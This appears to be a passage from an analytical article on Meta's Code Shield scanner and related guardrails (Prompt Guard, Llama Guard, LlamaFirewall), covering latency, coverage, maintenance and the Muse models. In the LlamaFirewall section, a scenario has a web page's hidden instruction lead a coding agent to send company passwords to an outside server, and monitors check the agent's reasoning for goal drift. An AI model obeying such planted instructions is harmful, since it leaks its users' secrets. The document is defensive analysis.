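| PyPI page, April 2024 | Over 98% | About 99% of requests within 70 ms | 90% within 450 ms |
| Wan and colleagues, July 2024 | 90% | Under 70 ms | About 300 ms for the full analysis |
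| LlamaFirewall documentation | About 90% | Under 70 ms | About 300 ms on average for the full analysis |

All three sources give the same typical time. But the full analysis runs on less than 2% of requests in the PyPI figures and on about 10% in the figures from Wan and colleagues and from Meta's LlamaFirewall documentation. Meta doesn't explain the difference. The later figures may come from traffic that contained more code, since a chatbot answer without code should rarely look suspicious.

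Even with the less favourable figures, the average delay is only about 100 milliseconds if 90% of scans take 70 milliseconds and the other 10% take 360. But one in ten of the full analyses in the PyPI figures took more than 450 milliseconds, and Meta gives no maximum. Meta also doesn't report the length of the scanned code, so a company that generates whole files should time the scans itself.

How noticeable the delay is depends on the product. In the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash took between 1.2 and 3 seconds to write a program. A 70-millisecond scan would add 2% to 6% to that time, which hardly matters in a chatbot. In an editor that suggests code as the developer types, an extra 300 milliseconds would be much more noticeable.

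Scanning more often slows down code generation. Lunghi and colleagues tested a method that ran Semgrep after every line the model wrote and restarted the model after an alert. With DeepSeek, this took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as writing the program without checks. Code Shield avoids most of that delay if the application scans each answer only once, after the model finishes writing it.

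## Code Shield's part in Meta's approach to open-model safety

Meta presents Code Shield as a partial defence. Wan and colleagues write that it is "not a panacea", and Meta described it as one part of a "system-level approach" to safety when releasing Llama 3.

Meta set out the argument for this approach in April 2024. A model is only one component of the products developers build with it, and those products have very different purposes. Some protections, such as choosing the training data, work well only when the company that trains the model carries them out, and others only when a developer builds them into a particular application. Meta therefore trains the model for safety and gives developers tools for the rest, which it says in its launch post puts the developer "in the driver's seat".

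While Meta was training Llama 3, experts tried to provoke harmful answers from it. Meta then showed the model examples of better answers and rewarded the kind that people preferred. It also tried to make the model refuse less often, because Llama 2 had sometimes turned down harmless requests. Meta wanted the model to answer questions such as "How do I kill a computer program?" The risk of over-refusal is a good reason to keep some protections outside the model, because an over-cautious model affects every product built on it, while a developer can adjust or remove a filter.

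Insecure code fits the argument fairly well, because the developer knows whether an MD5 call protects passwords or only finds duplicate photos. But that doesn't make insecure code mainly the developer's problem, because Meta could also train its models to write safer code, as PurpCode did with its own. Every product built on those models would then benefit without anyone installing anything.

### Which tool covers which risk

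In CyberSecEval 3, Wan and colleagues match Meta's guardrails to four risks for developers and their users. Besides Code Shield, they recommend two guardrails that are themselves language models: Prompt Guard, which looks for prompt injection and other attempts to override a model's instructions, and Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful prompts and answers.

| Risk | Guardrail | Result in Meta's tests | Other protections |
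|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code suggestions | Code Shield | Its detector caught 79% of insecure completions | Further static and dynamic analysis before release |
| Prompt injection | Prompt Guard | Caught 71.4% of planted instructions, with 1% false alarms | Secure application design |
| Requests to help with cyberattacks | Llama Guard 3 | Cut Llama 3 405B's compliance by 50.4% | Monitoring how people use the model |
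| Code-interpreter abuse | Llama Guard 3 | Cut compliance to zero | A sandbox first, then monitoring |

A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the system. Wan and colleagues call it the first priority for any application with a code interpreter and treat the model's refusals as an additional layer of protection.

The zero in the last row is only a small improvement, because Llama 3 405B produced malicious code in just 1% of these tests without Llama Guard. The tests used single prompts with no tricks to get around the model's training, and Wan and colleagues expect real attackers to find ways past both the model and the guardrail. Llama Guard also wrongly blocked 10% of a set of borderline but harmless requests when it checked both prompts and answers, compared with 2% when it checked only answers.

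In its launch post, Meta credits Code Shield with "code interpreter abuse prevention" and "secure command execution", but Wan and colleagues, writing three months later, recommend Llama Guard 3 for interpreter abuse and don't mention Code Shield. This may be because Llama Guard had no category for interpreter abuse until version 3, released in July 2024, so in April Code Shield was perhaps the closest tool Meta had. Meta still credits Code Shield, alongside Llama Guard, in a copy of the Purple Llama overview from March 2025 held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

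The July account is more convincing. Wan and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on prompts that ask for interpreter abuse, but their evidence for Code Shield concerns insecure code. Code can be malicious without being insecure, so a developer whose product runs the model's code should not rely on Code Shield to stop attackers.

### Developers can leave it out

None of these guardrails is part of the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run them without Code Shield, and Meta can't prevent this. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' developer guide *Mastering Llama Safety and Guardrails* (2026), whoever deploys an open-weight model is largely responsible for its safety in use.

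When misuse is deliberate, users' ability to remove the safeguard is a much smaller problem for Code Shield than for Llama Guard. Someone who wants a model to write ransomware doesn't care about a warning that the code uses a weak hash, and competent ransomware might pass the scan anyway. With Llama Guard, the people whose requests it would block are the ones with a reason to remove it. Wan and colleagues more or less concede this weakness when they recommend Llama Guard to "benign" hosting services.

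Carelessness is the bigger problem for Code Shield. Developers who worry about security may well install a scanner and probably review code too, but those who have never heard of SQL injection probably do neither, and the people whose data leaks are harmed. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could scan every answer, even if the developer hadn't thought of it, but with downloadable weights, the scan happens only if someone sets it up.

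Meta has made safety tools somewhat easier to adopt. *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) describes Meta's work with cloud providers such as AWS and Databricks to include safety tools with the Llama models they distribute. Meta was also building a safety layer into its reference system, an example application that developers can copy. These steps help developers who would use a scanner if it were already included, but they don't affect someone who takes the weights and ignores the accompanying tools.

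Meta generally answers critics of open release by arguing that open software tends to be safer, because many outsiders examine and improve it, and that safety is "a shared responsibility of everyone in the ecosystem".

The point about scrutiny is a fair answer to doubts about the tool's quality. Because Code Shield is open, outside researchers could test it and show how few C and C++ weaknesses it checks for. But scrutiny improves a tool only if someone acts on the findings, and by November 2025 Meta had still not replied to njmennona's report of missed SQL injections.

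Shared responsibility addresses the part of the objection about accidents, at least for developers who accept their share, but not the part about misuse, because attackers accept no responsibility.

For misuse, Meta relies mainly on a separate argument that its models didn't make attackers much more capable. Wan and colleagues gave hacking challenges to novices and experts, and found that they did not succeed significantly more often with help from Llama 3 405B than with a search engine, though the study could have detected only a large effect. They also had the model attempt the stages of a ransomware attack on a simulated victim's computer, but it failed to exploit the machine effectively or keep its access. This is decent evidence that releasing that model in 2024 added little danger. But the argument depends on the model being weak, so Meta has to make it again for every stronger model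 it releases.

### LlamaFirewall and code that agents run

On 29 April 2025, Meta released LlamaFirewall, which combines Code Shield with two other scanners for use with AI agents. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain that agents need more protection than chatbots because they edit production code and take consequential actions based on web pages and emails that anyone could have written.

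The scanners check different stages of an agent's work. PromptGuard 2, the successor to Prompt Guard, checks what the agent reads. Agent Alignment Checks, which Chennabasappa and colleagues describe as still experimental, uses a language model to examine the agent's written reasoning for signs that it has abandoned the user's goal. Code Shield checks the code the agent writes. Developers can add their own scanners by writing a regular expression or a prompt for a language model.

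Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside server. PromptGuard 2 might detect the instruction. If it doesn't, Agent Alignment Checks might flag that the agent is now planning something unrelated to the bug. If that fails too, only Code Shield is left, and it may not flag the code, because ordinary programs also send text to servers. Its rules would help more if the instruction were to build a database query in an unsafe way.

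A library of patterns for insecure code can't guarantee that malicious code is caught, so Meta's documentation is too optimistic when it says that Code Shield and the other scanners together offer a layered defence, "ensuring" that such code is identified and dealt with before it runs. Chennabasappa, a security engineer at Meta, was more cautious in an interview for Help Net Security's article *LlamaFirewall*. According to the article, the framework concentrates for now on prompt injection and insecure code, and its developers might cover malicious code execution in future.

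Missing insecure code matters more when an agent may run the code before anyone has read it, and a warning is less useful if nobody is there to see it. False alarms also do more harm, because one wrong block can stop a job that has already run for an hour.

A sandbox should still stand between an agent and the computer, even though Chennabasappa and colleagues call LlamaFirewall a "final layer of defense". The 2024 advice to put a sandbox first applies even more strongly to an agent that runs commands all day, because a sandbox limits the damage from code that no scanner recognised. OpenAI's Codex CLI already has a sandbox, and *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* proposes using the scanners alongside it.

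Chennabasappa and colleagues also report that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production. This is some evidence that the framework is practical, since Meta has to deal with its delays and false alarms. But they don't say in that statement which products use it or how many attacks it has stopped. Chennabasappa told Help Net Security that LlamaFirewall works with any AI system, not just Meta's, whether open or closed, as long as developers can add security mechanisms to it. This is easy to believe for Code Shield, because it needs only the text of the code.

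### Maintenance since 2024

Releases of the standalone Python package stopped in April 2024, but development of the wider project continued. The Ecosyste.ms record from March 2025 shows 278 commits (saved sets of changes) by 32 people in the Purple Llama repository, the latest on 14 February 2025. Meta had not archived the repository, which would have marked it as closed to further work. In April 2025, Meta added LlamaFirewall to Purple Llama.

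The documented coverage of Code Shield's rules has barely changed since 2023. In June 2026 Tech Jacks Solutions still listed the April 2025 versions of two related tools, Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, as the current releases. The most likely explanation is that Meta keeps Code Shield available without putting much work into it, although the evidence is too thin to rule out smaller updates. Teams that adopt the tool should check the dates of the rules they rely on and expect to write new ones themselves.

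### Meta's newest open models

Meta's policy on open models has changed twice since it released LlamaFirewall. After Llama 4 in April 2025, it published no open model for more than a year. AI Productivity's *Meta's Muse Spark Arrives Closed-Source with 16 Built-In Tools* reported that Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 without public weights. Code Shield was originally meant to help outsiders deploy Meta's latest model safely, but during that period it could help them only with older Llama models.

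Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. It also promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an essay published the same day that American open models should be the best in the world and called for removing the obstacles they face, according to a passage quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that Meta's board would get the power to define the company's AI safety criteria.

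Meta lists coding agents among the intended uses of Muse Glimmer, but the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, names neither Code Shield nor Llama Guard. It repeats the system-level argument in general terms, strongly recommending that developers deploy the model within a larger system with "additional guardrails", and suggests that a person confirm any action an agent can't undo. The April 2024 post that launched Llama 3, by contrast, introduced Code Shield by name.

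Meta hasn't withdrawn the older tools. In August 2026 the menu of Meta's developer site listed Llama Protections, the newer name for the Purple Llama tools, alongside the Muse models. But Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* mentions support only for the Llama 3 and Llama 4 lines. A developer could run Code Shield on code written by Muse Glimmer today, but the model card doesn't mention Code Shield.

The card also shows more emphasis on protections inside the model. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on examples of agents respecting the limits of their tools and resisting prompt injection. The results are mixed. In one test, 28.4% of prompt injection attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The card lists the main areas of risk that Meta evaluated as harmful content, agents' actions, privacy, and severe dangers such as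 cyberattacks, but does not include insecure code among them.

Training matters more for Muse Glimmer because Meta built it to run on a person's own computer, without a cloud service or network connection. In 2024, Wan and colleagues could recommend that responsible hosting companies monitor use and run guardrails. Muse Glimmer's user may also be its host, in which case no company checks the model's code before it runs, and the user has to install any scanner they want.
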